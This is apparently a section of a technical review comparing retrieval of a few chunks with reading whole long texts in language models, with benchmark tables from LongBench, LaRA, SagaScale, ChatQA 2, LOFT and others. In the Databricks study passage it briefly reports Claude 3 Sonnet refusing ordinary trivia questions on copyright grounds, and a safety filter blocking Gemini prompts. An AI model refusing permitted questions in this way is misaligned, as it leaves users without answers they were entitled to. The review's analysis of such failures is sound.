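The models were Gemini 1.5 Pro (a window of up to one million tokens), GPT-4o (128,000) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (16,000). As in Xu's study, the averages mix F1, ROUGE and multiple-choice accuracy.

| Model | Nine datasets, whole text | Nine datasets, five chunks | Seven shorter datasets, whole text | Seven shorter datasets, five chunks | En.MC, whole text | En.MC, five chunks |
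|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.70 | 37.33 | 45.53 | 37.92 | 85.57 | 51.09 |
| GPT-4o | 48.67 | 32.60 | 47.04 | 33.99 | 76.42 | 41.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.07 | 30.33 | 34.20 | 30.56 | 34.50 | 43.67 |

The researchers quote gaps of 7.6, 13.1 and 3.6 points, which match the averages over the seven shorter datasets, all from LongBench. Over all nine datasets, the gaps are 12.4, 16.1 and 1.7 points.

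GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher with retrieval on both sets of novels, by 9.2 points on En.MC and 0.7 on En.QA. The En.MC novels average about 143,000 words, or some 190,000 tokens, so less than a tenth of one fit in the model's window. GPT-4o could not fit an average novel in its window either, but it scored 35 points higher on En.MC with as much text as would fit than with five chunks. Qasper was an exception, where GPT-4o did slightly better with five chunks. Qasper's papers average 3,600 words, so five chunks already cover about 40% of one.

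Three of the datasets contain the same LongBench questions that Xu and colleagues used, so the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama2-70B (with its 32K window) can be compared directly. Both models used the Dragon retriever here:

| Dataset | Llama2-70B, whole text | Llama2-70B, five chunks | Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole text | Gemini 1.5 Pro, five chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.49 | 53.89 | 61.85 | 51.61 |
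| MuSiQue | 19.07 | 26.72 | 40.22 | 30.47 |
| MultiFieldQA | 48.35 | 52.91 | 52.33 | 53.08 |
| Average | 38.97 | 44.51 | 51.47 | 45.05 |

With five chunks, the newer model scored almost the same as the old one, but with the whole text it scored 12.5 points more. Models got much better at reading long texts between 2023 and 2024, while retrieval did not get worse. Five chunks seem to have limited how much a stronger model could improve the score. Xu and colleagues had extended the context window of a 4,096-token model with a short extra training run, while Google and OpenAI released their models with long windows. The retrieved text stayed at about 1,500 words, or roughly 2,000 tokens, although Gemini could have read 500 times as much.

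The DeepMind team also varied the number of chunks for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the seven shorter datasets. The model scored 20.24 with one chunk, 37.92 with five, 44.06 with 50 and 44.12 with 100, against 45.53 with the whole text. Most of the gap closes by 50 chunks, but those chunks already contain 95% of the tokens. With 100 chunks the prompt is as long as the whole text, yet the score is still 1.4 points lower. The chunks are sorted by similarity to the question, and reading the text out of order probably lowers the score slightly.

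### Identical answers

For 63% of the questions, the model gave exactly the same answer from five chunks as from the whole text, though some of these answers were wrong. Reading the whole text for those questions used far more tokens without changing the answer, and the two methods differed only on the other 37%. The team used this finding to design Self-Route, which reads the whole text only if the model judges the chunks insufficient.

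If the 63% held for Gemini on the seven shorter datasets, its average whole-text lead of 7.6 points would amount to about 20 points on the remaining questions.

### Why five passages were not enough

To find out what retrieval had missed, the researchers looked at questions that the model declined to answer from the chunks. They sorted some by hand, found four typical causes, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro classify the rest.

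Some questions are multi-hop, such as one that asks for the nationality of a song's performer without naming the performer. The need for multiple steps was the main cause of retrieval failures on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

Other questions are too general to search for. "What did the group think about Dave leaving?" could match almost any part of a meeting, and the answer may combine the views of several people. Most failures on QMSum, the set of meeting transcripts, involved questions like this.

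A retriever can also fail on a long, complex question. One example asks for the home stadium of a football team identified only as the one, coached by Art Briles, that beat the Huskies in the Alamo Bowl. The retriever has to fit all of these conditions into one vector.

The last cause of failure is a question whose answer the text only implies. One such question, "What caused the shadow behind Koerber's ship?", is about a story that doesn't mention the shadow where it gives the cause. The passage with the answer therefore doesn't resemble the question, and a reader has to connect the two. Implied answers accounted for most of the failures on NarrativeQA.

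The classification covers only refusals, so it leaves out questions that the model answered wrongly from misleading chunks. Gemini also saw only the question and the chunks, not the full text, so it had to infer what was missing.

The DeepMind team hid a sentence with a passkey in irrelevant text and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for the passkey. The model answered correctly 80.34% of the time with retrieval and 65.25% with the whole text. When the team asked for the "special token" instead, accuracy fell to 4.58% with retrieval but was 69.32% with the whole text. When the text held two passkeys and the question was which was larger, accuracy was 47.63% with retrieval and 64.24% with the whole text. A researcher could make either method win by choosing the question, so hidden-sentence tests are weak evidence of which is better on real documents.

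### Four kinds of question in LaRA

*LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods by type of question, using 2,326 questions about novels, company financial reports and academic papers. The texts are either 20,000 to 30,000 or 80,000 to 120,000 tokens long, chosen to nearly fill context windows of 32K and 128K without truncation. The retrieval system selected five chunks of 600 tokens using a mix of BM25 and vector similarity. GPT-4o judged the answers, which avoids the low F1 scores that correct but wordy answers get.

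Location questions ask for a fact stated in one sentence or paragraph. Reasoning questions need a calculation or an inference, such as a growth rate from a financial report. Comparison questions need information from two separate parts of the text. Hallucination detection questions look answerable but are not, and the right response is that the text does not mention the matter.

The second and third columns of the table give the average lead of the whole text over retrieval for 11 models, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean retrieval did better.

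| Task | 11 models, 32K | 11 models, 128K | GPT-4o, 128K, whole text | GPT-4o, 128K, five chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.08 | −5.25 | 87.70 | 82.22 |
| Reasoning | 4.66 | −1.39 | 79.35 | 70.26 |
| Comparison | 15.22 | 14.30 | 64.74 | 40.84 |
| Hallucination detection | −10.38 | −22.36 | 56.34 | 67.33 |
| All four | 2.40 | −3.68 | 72.03 | 65.16 |

Comparison questions gave retrieval the most trouble. Some describe one side of the comparison in detail and barely mention the other, so the retriever finds only one of the two passages. Others describe the comparison in abstract terms that match no passage well.

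Retrieval's lead on hallucination detection is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a long text gives the model more material from which to construct a wrong answer. But a model that declined every question would score 100% on this task and zero on the other three. Five chunks often lack the answer, so they probably make a model decline more often in general, which can only help its score on this task. Without this task, GPT-4o's advantage from reading the whole 128K text instead of retrieved chunks rises from 6.9 points to 12.8.

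The overall average gap of −3.68 at 128K also comes almost entirely from one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, which scored 15.21 with the whole text and 53.33 with chunks. The average gap for the other ten models is −0.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with the whole text by 7 to 10 points, while Llama-3.3-70B and most of the smaller open models did better with chunks.

### Weaker readers still gain from retrieval

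Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) found a similar split on much harder questions in *LongBench v2*, a benchmark of 503 four-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to two million words. They rejected a question if three AI models all got it right, or if a human expert with a search tool could answer it within three minutes. This should remove most questions that a simple search can solve.

They cut the texts into 512-token chunks and gave the models between 4 and 256 of them, in their original order. Qwen2.5 scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 tokens of retrieved text than when it filled its 128,000-token window without retrieval. GPT-4o's best score with retrieval came from using 256 chunks, which also fill a 128,000-token window, and was still 0.6 points below its score without retrieval.

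On 503 questions, 4.1 points is about 21 questions and 0.6 points is three, so GPT-4o's two results are effectively equal. Picking the best of seven chunk counts also favours retrieval slightly. Bai and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 without YaRN, a method of rescaling positions for long texts, which may have made the model worse at reading the full window. Even the result in favour of retrieval did not come from a few passages, since 32,000 tokens is about 16 times the amount that the DeepMind researchers retrieved.

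Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Retrieve*, provide a cleaner test of model size, because they ran both benchmarks on models of one family. They retrieved 600-token chunks, five for LaRA and seven for LongBench v2, and graded the LaRA answers from 0 to 4. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models without extended reasoning:

| Qwen3 parameters | LaRA, whole text | LaRA, chunks | LongBench v2, whole text | LongBench v2, chunks |
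|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.13 | 2.70 | 29% | 34% |
| 4 billion | 2.89 | 3.08 | 30% | 33% |
| 8 billion | 2.98 | 3.13 | 40% | 36% |
| 30 billion | 3.37 | 3.18 | 40% | 42% |
| 235 billion | 3.46 | 3.32 | 47% | 46% |

On LaRA, models begin to score higher with the whole text than with retrieval somewhere between 8 and 30 billion parameters. The LongBench v2 results are noisier, since one point is only five questions. When the 235-billion-parameter model reasoned at length before answering, it scored 52% on LongBench v2 with the whole text and 45% with retrieved chunks, widening the gap from one point to seven. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 53% with the whole text and 49% with chunks.

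Xu's study found the reverse, with only the larger Llama 2 model gaining from retrieval at 32K. Both results make sense if retrieval helps most when a model reads short prompts well and long ones badly. By 2025 the large models could read long texts well, while the small ones had learned to use retrieved chunks but still read 100,000-token texts poorly.

### Whole novels and the newest models

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the longest texts in these comparisons. It contains 1,124 questions about 103 novels, which average more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. Twelve models answered the questions from the whole book, from the top three chunks of 512 tokens, or by searching the book in up to eight steps. If a book did not fit in a model's context window, the whole-text method scored zero on the questions about that book.

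With those zeros included, the whole text had no advantage on average. On the books that fit, it beat the top three chunks by 10.9 points and the stepwise search by 4.4. Every whole-text score from GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models, which can take in a million tokens, was above 64.8%, the best that any of the twelve models scored with stepwise search. But three chunks make up only about 0.6% of an average English novel in the set, and the gain from searching repeatedly suggests that the single search often missed what the model needed.

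Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested newer models in November 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol each input as files. The model searched the files for words, read short excerpts and searched again, and its prompt never exceeded a limit of between 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. Unlike a model given the top five chunks, it could change its search after seeing what it found.

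AA-LCR has 100 questions, each of which requires reasoning over about 100,000 tokens of documents. Opus 4.5 scored 84% with the 16,000-token limit and 65% with the documents in its prompt. GPT 5.6 Sol scored 83% with the limit and 82% with the documents in its prompt. On LOONG, which has 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases and papers, searching raised Opus 4.5's average score from 70.1 to 79.3 and GPT 5.6 Sol's from 79.3 to 82.7.

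The short prompts may not explain these gains. According to Belcak's token counts for LOONG, the models wrote roughly 200 tokens or fewer per question when they had the whole text, and more than 4,000 when they searched. The searching models thus had more room to reason, which can matter a great deal on such questions. On LongBench v2 in 2024, for example, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o scored 50.1%, both without retrieval. A fair test would let the model reason for just as long with the whole text in its prompt.

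Belcak and colleagues also report near-equal scores on LongBench v2. Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% when searching and 68.0% in the baseline, while GPT 5.6 Sol scored 72.6% and 70.8%. The baseline models probably searched the files too, keeping their full history in the window, rather than reading the texts in full. The 503 texts total about 70 million tokens, but in the baseline runs Opus 4.5 took in only 17.6 million new tokens and GPT 5.6 Sol only 9.1 million.

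Neither model was among the strongest by the end of 2026, and none of these studies compares a current leading model's answers from the whole text with its answers from the top few chunks. The evidence that reading the whole text beats reading a few passages therefore comes mostly from models of 2024 and 2025. Newer models are unlikely to have become worse at reading long texts, but it is unclear whether they have also become better at using five chunks.

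### Answers the model already knows

Many of these datasets use Wikipedia articles or published novels, which language models have probably seen in training. A model that has memorized an answer can give it regardless of what the prompt contains. This raises the scores of both methods and tends to shrink the gap between them, because the model can still answer correctly when the retriever makes a mistake.

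The DeepMind team noticed that models sometimes gave the exact wording of the reference answer, such as "meticulously", when it did not appear in the supplied text. So they told the models to answer only from the passage. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was given the whole text, this instruction lowered its average on the seven shorter datasets from 50.57 to 45.53, and its MuSiQue score from 54.56 to 40.22. Some of the drop may come from extra caution about answers that the text does support, so the drop does not measure exactly how much the model had memorised.

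They also tried removing the MuSiQue questions that a model could answer with no text. For Gemini, 133 of the 200 questions were left:

| MuSiQue questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole text | Five chunks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 40.22 | 26.56 | 13.7 |
| The 67 it could answer without text | 57.0 | 48.5 | 8.5 |
| The other 133 | 31.76 | 15.51 | 16.3 |

The middle row is calculated from the other two. The whole text's advantage for Gemini was almost twice as large on the questions it could not answer from memory, so memory had hidden part of that advantage on this dataset. The questions it could answer from memory may also be easier in general. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the filter removed a small lead, leaving scores of 13.00 with the whole text and 13.05 with chunks on 150 questions.

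Designers of later benchmarks tried to keep models from answering from memory. For LaRA, Li and colleagues used financial reports and papers from 2024 and replaced the characters' names in the novels. Bai and colleagues tested models on the LongBench v2 questions without the texts, and most scored 25% to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 33.1% overall and 40.0% on questions about single documents, so it probably knew some of the documents. LongBench v2 and LaRA have been public since December 2024 and February 2025, respectively, and models trained after that may have been trained on the questions.

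Du and colleagues used the strictest filter. They asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro every question without the book and deleted any that at least one model answered correctly. This removed most of the 11,584 questions they had generated. On the 1,124 that remained after all their checks, the best closed-book score was 11.7%, so memory can explain little of the whole text's 10.9-point lead on the novels that fit in the context window.

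## How much retrieved text to read, and in what order

In most of the tests where reading the whole text worked better than retrieval, retrieval supplied about 2,000 tokens of passages, an amount that suited the 4,096-token windows of 2023. A model with a 128,000-token window can read about 60 times as much, so a developer has to choose how many chunks to put in the prompt and in what order.

### Recall and distraction

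Retrieving more chunks makes it more likely that the evidence is in the prompt, but it also adds distractors and spreads the model's attention over more text. If a model is right only when it has the evidence, its accuracy is the product of two quantities:

$$A(k) = R(k) \cdot a(k)$$

Here $R(k)$ is the recall at $k$, and $a(k)$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly when the evidence is among the $k$ chunks. The numbers in this example are invented:

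| k | Recall | Accuracy when the evidence is present | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Going from 5 chunks to 20 raises recall by a third and lowers the reader's accuracy by about 6%, so the overall result improves. Going from 20 to 100 raises recall by only 15% and lowers the reader's accuracy by about 18%, so the overall result gets worse.

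Models also answer some questions correctly without the evidence, from memory or by guessing. If $b$ is their accuracy in that case, the formula becomes

$$A(k) = R(k) \cdot a(k) + (1 - R(k)) \cdot b$$

If $b = 0.30$, which is also an invented value, the three results are 0.66, 0.74 and 0.67. Twenty chunks are still best, but the gap between the best and worst settings shrinks from 0.14 to 0.08. A test built on well-known facts will therefore make the choice of $k$ look less important than it is for private documents.

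### Twenty models with up to 125,000 tokens of retrieved text

Leng, Havens and colleagues at the software company Databricks measured both sides of this trade-off in *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024). They gave 20 models prompts of 2,000 to 125,000 tokens, filled with retrieved 512-token chunks. The questions came from Natural Questions, FinanceBench (financial reports) and a set about Databricks' products. The document collections behind them hold roughly 20 to 80 million tokens each, too many to fit in a prompt. GPT-4o graded the answers.

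The amount of text needed to find the evidence varied by dataset. On Natural Questions, recall was 84.5% with one chunk and 100% with 13. On FinanceBench, it was 9.7% with one chunk, 60.3% with 29 and 91.6% with 189. Financial reports closely resemble one another, which probably makes the right page hard to pick out.

The table gives recall and the share of correct answers, both averaged over the three datasets, in percent.

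| Prompt length | Recall | o1-preview | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 49.6 | 58.2 | 46.7 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| 4K | 71.2 | 74.7 | 67.1 | 59.1 | 54.7 |
| 8K | 80.0 | 77.2 | 72.1 | 61.5 | 53.6 |
| 16K | 85.3 | 78.7 | 75.2 | 62.3 | 52.3 |
| 32K | 91.4 | 79.9 | 75.9 | 59.4 | 48.5 |
| 64K | 94.7 | 83.1 | 76.9 | 58.7 | 38.3 |
| 125K | 97.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 42.6 | 15.0 |

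At 2,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy is nearly as high as recall. Recall almost doubles as more text is retrieved, but GPT-4o's accuracy barely improves beyond 16,000 tokens because the model makes worse use of the evidence in longer prompts. Accuracy peaks at 16,000 tokens for the larger Llama model and at 4,000 for the smaller one. In the shortest prompts, the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview is higher than recall, so it must have answered some questions without the evidence. Two of the three prompts told models to use their own knowledge if no passage was relevant.

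Most of the 20 models' scores rose and then fell in this way. Leng and colleagues name seven models that improved up to about 100,000 tokens, but some of them peaked earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, peaked at 74.8% with 32,000 tokens and fell to 73.2% at 96,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower than the best models but was very stable, with 63.6% at 96,000 tokens and 60.9% at two million.

The models also failed in different ways. On Natural Questions, every prompt of 8,000 tokens or more contained the evidence, so the retriever did not cause the errors in longer prompts. Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer on copyright grounds, for example when asked who played Mrs Warboys in the sitcom *One Foot in the Grave*. Mixtral repeated a single Chinese character, and DBRX, Databricks' own model, summarised the passages instead of answering. Google's safety filter blocked more of Gemini 1.5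 Pro's prompts as they got longer. The team left blocked questions out of the scores, so Gemini's scores overstate how well it would have worked for a user.

Leng and colleagues suspect that developers had trained models to be helpful and safe mainly on short prompts. Newer models may well not have these particular faults.

### Distractors from a strong retriever

Distractors remain a problem even with a better retriever. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) compared BM25 with e5, a stronger vector-based retriever, on Natural Questions. When each retrieved 40 passages, e5 found the evidence for 90% of questions and BM25 for 73%. As they added passages from e5, the accuracy of all four models they tested rose at first, then levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, it mostly kept rising or fell only slightly.

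This is partly because a strong retriever usually finds the evidence early, so the passages further down its ranking add little except distractors, while a weak one is still finding evidence there. To isolate the effect of the distractors, Jin and colleagues gave three models one passage with the answer and a growing number of wrong ones, which they picked at random or with one of three retrievers. The better the retriever, the more its wrong passages lowered accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro did well with random passages but not with retrieved ones.

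The wrong passages that a strong retriever returns look more like answers than random passages usually do. Tests that hide a fact in random filler therefore make long prompts look easier to use than they are in practice.

Models tend to neglect the middle of a prompt, and reordering the passages to account for this takes little compute. Jin and colleagues put the highest-ranked passages at the two ends, so that five passages appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. This consistently helped the two models they tried, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-Nemo 12B, when there were many passages, but made almost no difference when there were few.

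They also fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Mistral-Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro on questions with long lists of retrieved passages. On datasets outside the training mix, the tuned models beat the chat versions, and their accuracy fell less as the number of passages grew. Part of the gain may come from learning the expected form of answer, as in RA-DIT, but that would not explain the slower decline. Training a model to write a paragraph identifying the relevant passages before it answers helped further.

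Gemma did best at every test length when it was trained with 40 passages, the most it could take in, which agrees with what Izacard and Grave found for Fusion-in-Decoder. It also did best after training on passages from both BM25 and e5. A model trained only on BM25's passages adapted better to Contriever, which behaves like BM25, while one trained only on e5's adapted better to a retriever similar to e5. Each model seems to have learned to resist the kind of distractor it saw in training.

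### ChatQA 2 and the number of chunks

A model that copes with distractors can read far more than five chunks, and retrieval may then catch up with the whole text. Xu, Ping and colleagues (2024) tested this at Nvidia in *ChatQA 2*. They extended Llama 3 70B from a window of 8,000 tokens to 128,000 by training it on eight billion more tokens, then tuned it on instructions, questions with supplied passages, and long documents. Their retriever, E5-Mistral, accepts passages of up to 32,000 tokens, whereas most earlier ones stopped at 512. This let them use chunks of 1,200 tokens, which break up an argument less often than shorter ones do.

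The table gives results on En.QA and En.MC, the two sets of questions about novels. Each score is the average of F1 on En.QA and accuracy on En.MC.

| Model | Five chunks (6,000 tokens) | Best larger number | Long text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-ChatQA-2-70B | 57.23 | 64.55 (30 chunks, 36,000 tokens) | 64.29 |
| Qwen2-72B | 46.67 | 52.95 (20 chunks, 24,000 tokens) | 52.22 |

Retrieving more text closed a gap of seven points for the first model and more than five for the second. Xu and colleagues conclude that retrieval does better than the long text, but the margins are only 0.26 and 0.73 points. En.MC has about 229 questions, so one question moves this average by 0.22 points. The number of chunks also differs between the two models, which suggests that the team reported the best of several settings. That would favour retrieval slightly.

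The long-text scores also have a handicap, because an average novel does not fit in either model's 128,000-token window. Retrieval did as well as reading the part of the book that fit, which is a weaker result than doing as well as reading the whole book.

On six datasets with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, increasing the retrieved text from 3,000 to 24,000 tokens always helped. Retrieval slightly outperformed reading the whole text at about 12,000 tokens. But the average text in three of the datasets (Qasper, QuALITY and MultiFieldQA) is shorter than that, so retrieval at that setting returned most or all of the document.

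These results differ from those of Nvidia's 2023 study, in which Llama2-70B did worse with 20 chunks than with five or ten. The newer model had trained on long documents and could use the extra chunks.

### Chunks in the order of the text

Most systems order the chunks by relevance, which can scramble a story. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (Yu, Xu and Akkiraju, 2024) kept the same top-k chunks but sorted them by their position in the book.

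With Llama 3.1 70B and 128 chunks of 128 tokens (about 16,000 tokens), this ordering raised F1 on En.QA from 38.40 to 44.43. On En.MC, with 192 chunks, it raised accuracy from 81.22% to 88.65%. Each pair of runs used the same text, so the gains came from the order alone. With eight chunks, the order made little difference.

Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) found the same with GPT-4o and 100-token chunks in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*. They ran each setting on En.MC five times, and the scores usually varied by less than a point. The table gives accuracy in percent.

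| Retrieved tokens | Chunks by similarity | Chunks in document order |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| 5,000 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| 10,000 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| 20,000 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| 30,000 | 87.8 | 93.1 |
| 40,000 | 86.6 | 91.9 |

Fifteen short chunks from a novel are mostly isolated fragments, so their order hardly matters. Among 300 chunks, many are adjacent or come from the same scene, and putting them in their original order restores some of the story.

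On QuALITY, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about five points when it read the text out of order. The texts average about 5,800 tokens, so with a limit of 8,000 tokens the retriever returns nearly every chunk. GPT-4o scored 91.2% on the intact text, 90.4% on the chunks in document order and 85.9% on the chunks in order of similarity. Reading chunks out of order probably also lowered Llama2-70B's score on QuALITY with 20 ranked chunks.

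Laitenberger and colleagues also tested two more elaborate systems, and neither did as well as simply sorting the chunks. RAPTOR retrieves from a tree of summaries that a model writes in advance. It scored 85.0% with 30,000 tokens. ReadAgent has the model summarise the book page by page and then choose pages to reread. It scored 90.3% but used 86,000 tokens per question.

Yu's team goes further and argues that retrieval in document order beats the whole text. Llama 3.1 70B scored 47.25 on En.QA with 48,000 retrieved tokens and 34.26 without retrieval. But without retrieval it read only 117,000 tokens of each novel, so much of an average book was missing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a whole novel, scored 43.08 on En.QA and 85.57 on En.MC. Llama's best scores with retrieval were higher, at 47.25 and 88.65, despite its much smaller window. A proper test would compare the complete novel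 with the sorted chunks in the same model.

Small differences between studies are weak evidence here. Llama 3.1 70B without retrieval scored about four points higher on both datasets in the ChatQA 2 runs than in Yu and colleagues' runs. GPT-4o's score on En.MC varied much more, from 41% in the DeepMind comparison with five chunks (about 2,000 tokens) to about 76% in Laitenberger's tests with 1,500 tokens. The later tests used a newer version of GPT-4o, much smaller chunks and a prompt that asked for a short explanation before the answer, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

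Document order is well defined only within a single text, and these two studies tested only that case. When the chunks come from many articles, a system can group them by article and sort them within each one, but it must order the articles some other way.

### Sufficient context

An accuracy score does not show whether the retriever missed the evidence or the model misused it. Recall helps, but it needs a labelled answer or passage, and a passage can contain the right words without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different test. A question $Q$ with context $C$ has sufficient context if and only if some answer $A'$ is a plausible answer to $Q$ given the information in $C$.

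The definition does not require $A'$ to be correct, so a system can apply it to a new question whose answer nobody knows. For multi-hop questions, the context has to supply every link. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to say where Bob was born, unless the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient, because it indicates the Paris in France.

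Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the definition automatically. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, compared with 81% for a check of whether the reference answer appeared in the text. They then sorted the questions in three datasets and found that 55.4% of those in MuSiQue lacked sufficient context, even though that dataset supplies its own passages.

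The large models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well when the context was sufficient, but when it was insufficient they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often made mistakes or declined even with sufficient context. Better retrieval would therefore help the large models more than the small ones, which also need to get better at using the text they are given.

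Models also answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. This was still common after the team removed questions that a model could answer closed-book, so memory of the exact fact doesn't fully explain these answers. A partial clue may be enough to help the model recall the answer or narrow down a guess. In the formula above, $b$ can therefore be large, and a system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers.

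Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. The share of correct answers among the questions it answered rose by 2% to 10%. Fine-tuning a Mistral model to decline was less successful, because the model declined more often but also gave fewer correct answers.

### A diagnosis from October 2026

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) studied where newer models fail. Their main test uses 609 news articles totaling about 1.2 million tokens, with questions that need two to four facts from different articles. The retriever searched 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens. Over 2,255 questions, the top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact 82% of the time but all the needed facts only 19% of the time.

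They then gave 50 of the questions to three models, with 4 to 200 chunks. For comparison, each model also answered from a bundle of about 58,000 tokens that contained every article with a needed fact and 20 others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt asked only for an answer.

| Text in the prompt | All needed facts present | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
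|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 chunks | 14 | 58 | 24 | 38 |
| 10 chunks | 28 | 60 | 36 | 44 |
| 25 chunks | 44 | 70 | 38 | 50 |
| 50 chunks | 58 | 72 | 56 | 58 |
| 100 chunks | 64 | 74 | 58 | 58 |
| 200 chunks | 90 | 78 | 68 | 70 |
| Bundle of articles | 100 | 82 | 68 | 80 |

Accuracy rises with the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains all the needed facts. Models are 22 to 36 points less accurate with ten chunks than with the bundle of right articles, and 0 to 10 points less accurate with 200 chunks. Giving each model the right articles removes between half and two thirds of the errors it makes with ten chunks, which supports the paper's title for a retriever that returns ten chunks.

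However, this differs from the usual comparison of retrieval and long context because the researchers always put the right articles in the bundle, while the retriever had to find them among 609. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the gap to searching the full collection. A real long-context system would have to read all 1.2 million tokens, more than most current context windows hold, or use a retriever to pick the articles. With only 50 questions, each score also has a margin of error of 10 points or more.

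Other results in the study are evidence against the "not reading" half of the title. Even with every needed article in the prompt, the models got 18% to 32% of the questions wrong. When they also had to cite every line that supported the answer, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave a correct answer with complete citations for 28% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 8%. GPT-5 answered 58% of the questions correctly from four chunks, although those chunks contained all the labelled facts for only 14% of the questions. It probably guessed or remembered some answers, and some of the labelled facts may not have been necessary.

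In a smaller experiment, researchers hid facts in random book text of up to a million characters and retrieved enough of it to include every needed fact. They compared this with an ordinary stretch of text of about the same length that also contained the facts. GPT-4o did better with the retrieved text at four of five lengths, by up to 31 points. GPT-4.1 did worse with it at all five, by up to 34 points, and GPT-5's scores on the two texts differed by at most six points. Since both texts contained the needed facts, these differences come from how the models read them.

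Sorting the same retrieved chunks with a reranker, a model trained to judge how relevant a passage is to a question, improved the answers in 15 of 20 comparisons. Each comparison used only eight questions, so this is weak evidence, but it again suggests that the improvement comes from how models read the chunks. In this test the best order put the most relevant chunks first, unlike in the tests on novels, because isolated facts in random text have no story for another order to restore.

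The study's second set of real documents consists of research papers. Each question identifies its paper only by an author's surname or a few words of the title. Retrieval and full reading both have access to the same 11 papers. On the 38 answerable questions, five models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when given all the papers than when given three retrieved paragraphs in the better of two presentations. Three paragraphs are very few, so this result is little evidence about retrieval with a larger limit.

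When the retriever searched about 280 papers, it often missed evidence because a paragraph seldom contains its own paper's title. Putting the title in front of each paragraph before computing its vector, with no other change, raised the share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten from 43.5% to 61.0%. GPT-5's score on the answerable questions rose from 0.47 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 when it read the 11 supplied papers.

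## Putting the whole collection in the window

The open-domain question answering systems described so far all used a retriever to find the evidence. With a million-token window, a developer can instead paste in a whole small collection and ask the model to answer from it, or to name the documents that contain the answer, a task called in-context retrieval. A model that did this task reliably would make the retriever unnecessary for any collection that fits in the window.

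### How LOFT builds its prompts

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *LOFT*, using a benchmark they first released in 2024. Its collections hold about 32,000, 128,000 or one million tokens. To build one, they took the passages that answer a dataset's questions, added random passages until the collection reached the target size, and shuffled them. Each dataset has at most 100 test questions, which share one collection. The 128,000-token collection for Natural Questions has 883 passages of about 110 tokens each.

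The prompt starts with instructions, followed by the whole collection, five solved examples and the question. Each passage has a number, which appears before and after its text. In one example, the question is what year the 2016 Best Footballer in Asia was born, and the solution cites document 54, about the award, and document 0, about the winner, Shinji Okazaki.

Lee and colleagues changed one part of the prompt at a time and averaged Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores over 11 tests with 128,000 tokens. The full prompt scored 64%. Removing the second copy of each passage's number lowered the average to 59%. A decoder-only model processes the first copy before it reaches the passage, so only the second copy can carry information about the content. Giving each solved example its own ten passages, instead of the shared collection, lowered the average to 55%, and putting the question before the collection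 lowered it to 51%. Putting the question last also lets developers process the collection once and reuse the work for later questions.

### Gemini 1.5 Pro against a retriever

With a 128,000-token context, Gemini 1.5 Pro found the right documents about as well as Gecko, a Google retriever that compares vectors as DPR does. Across 13 text datasets, Gemini averaged 77% and Gecko 76%, while GPT-4o averaged 67% and Claude 3 Opus 65%. None of the three language models was trained specifically for the task.

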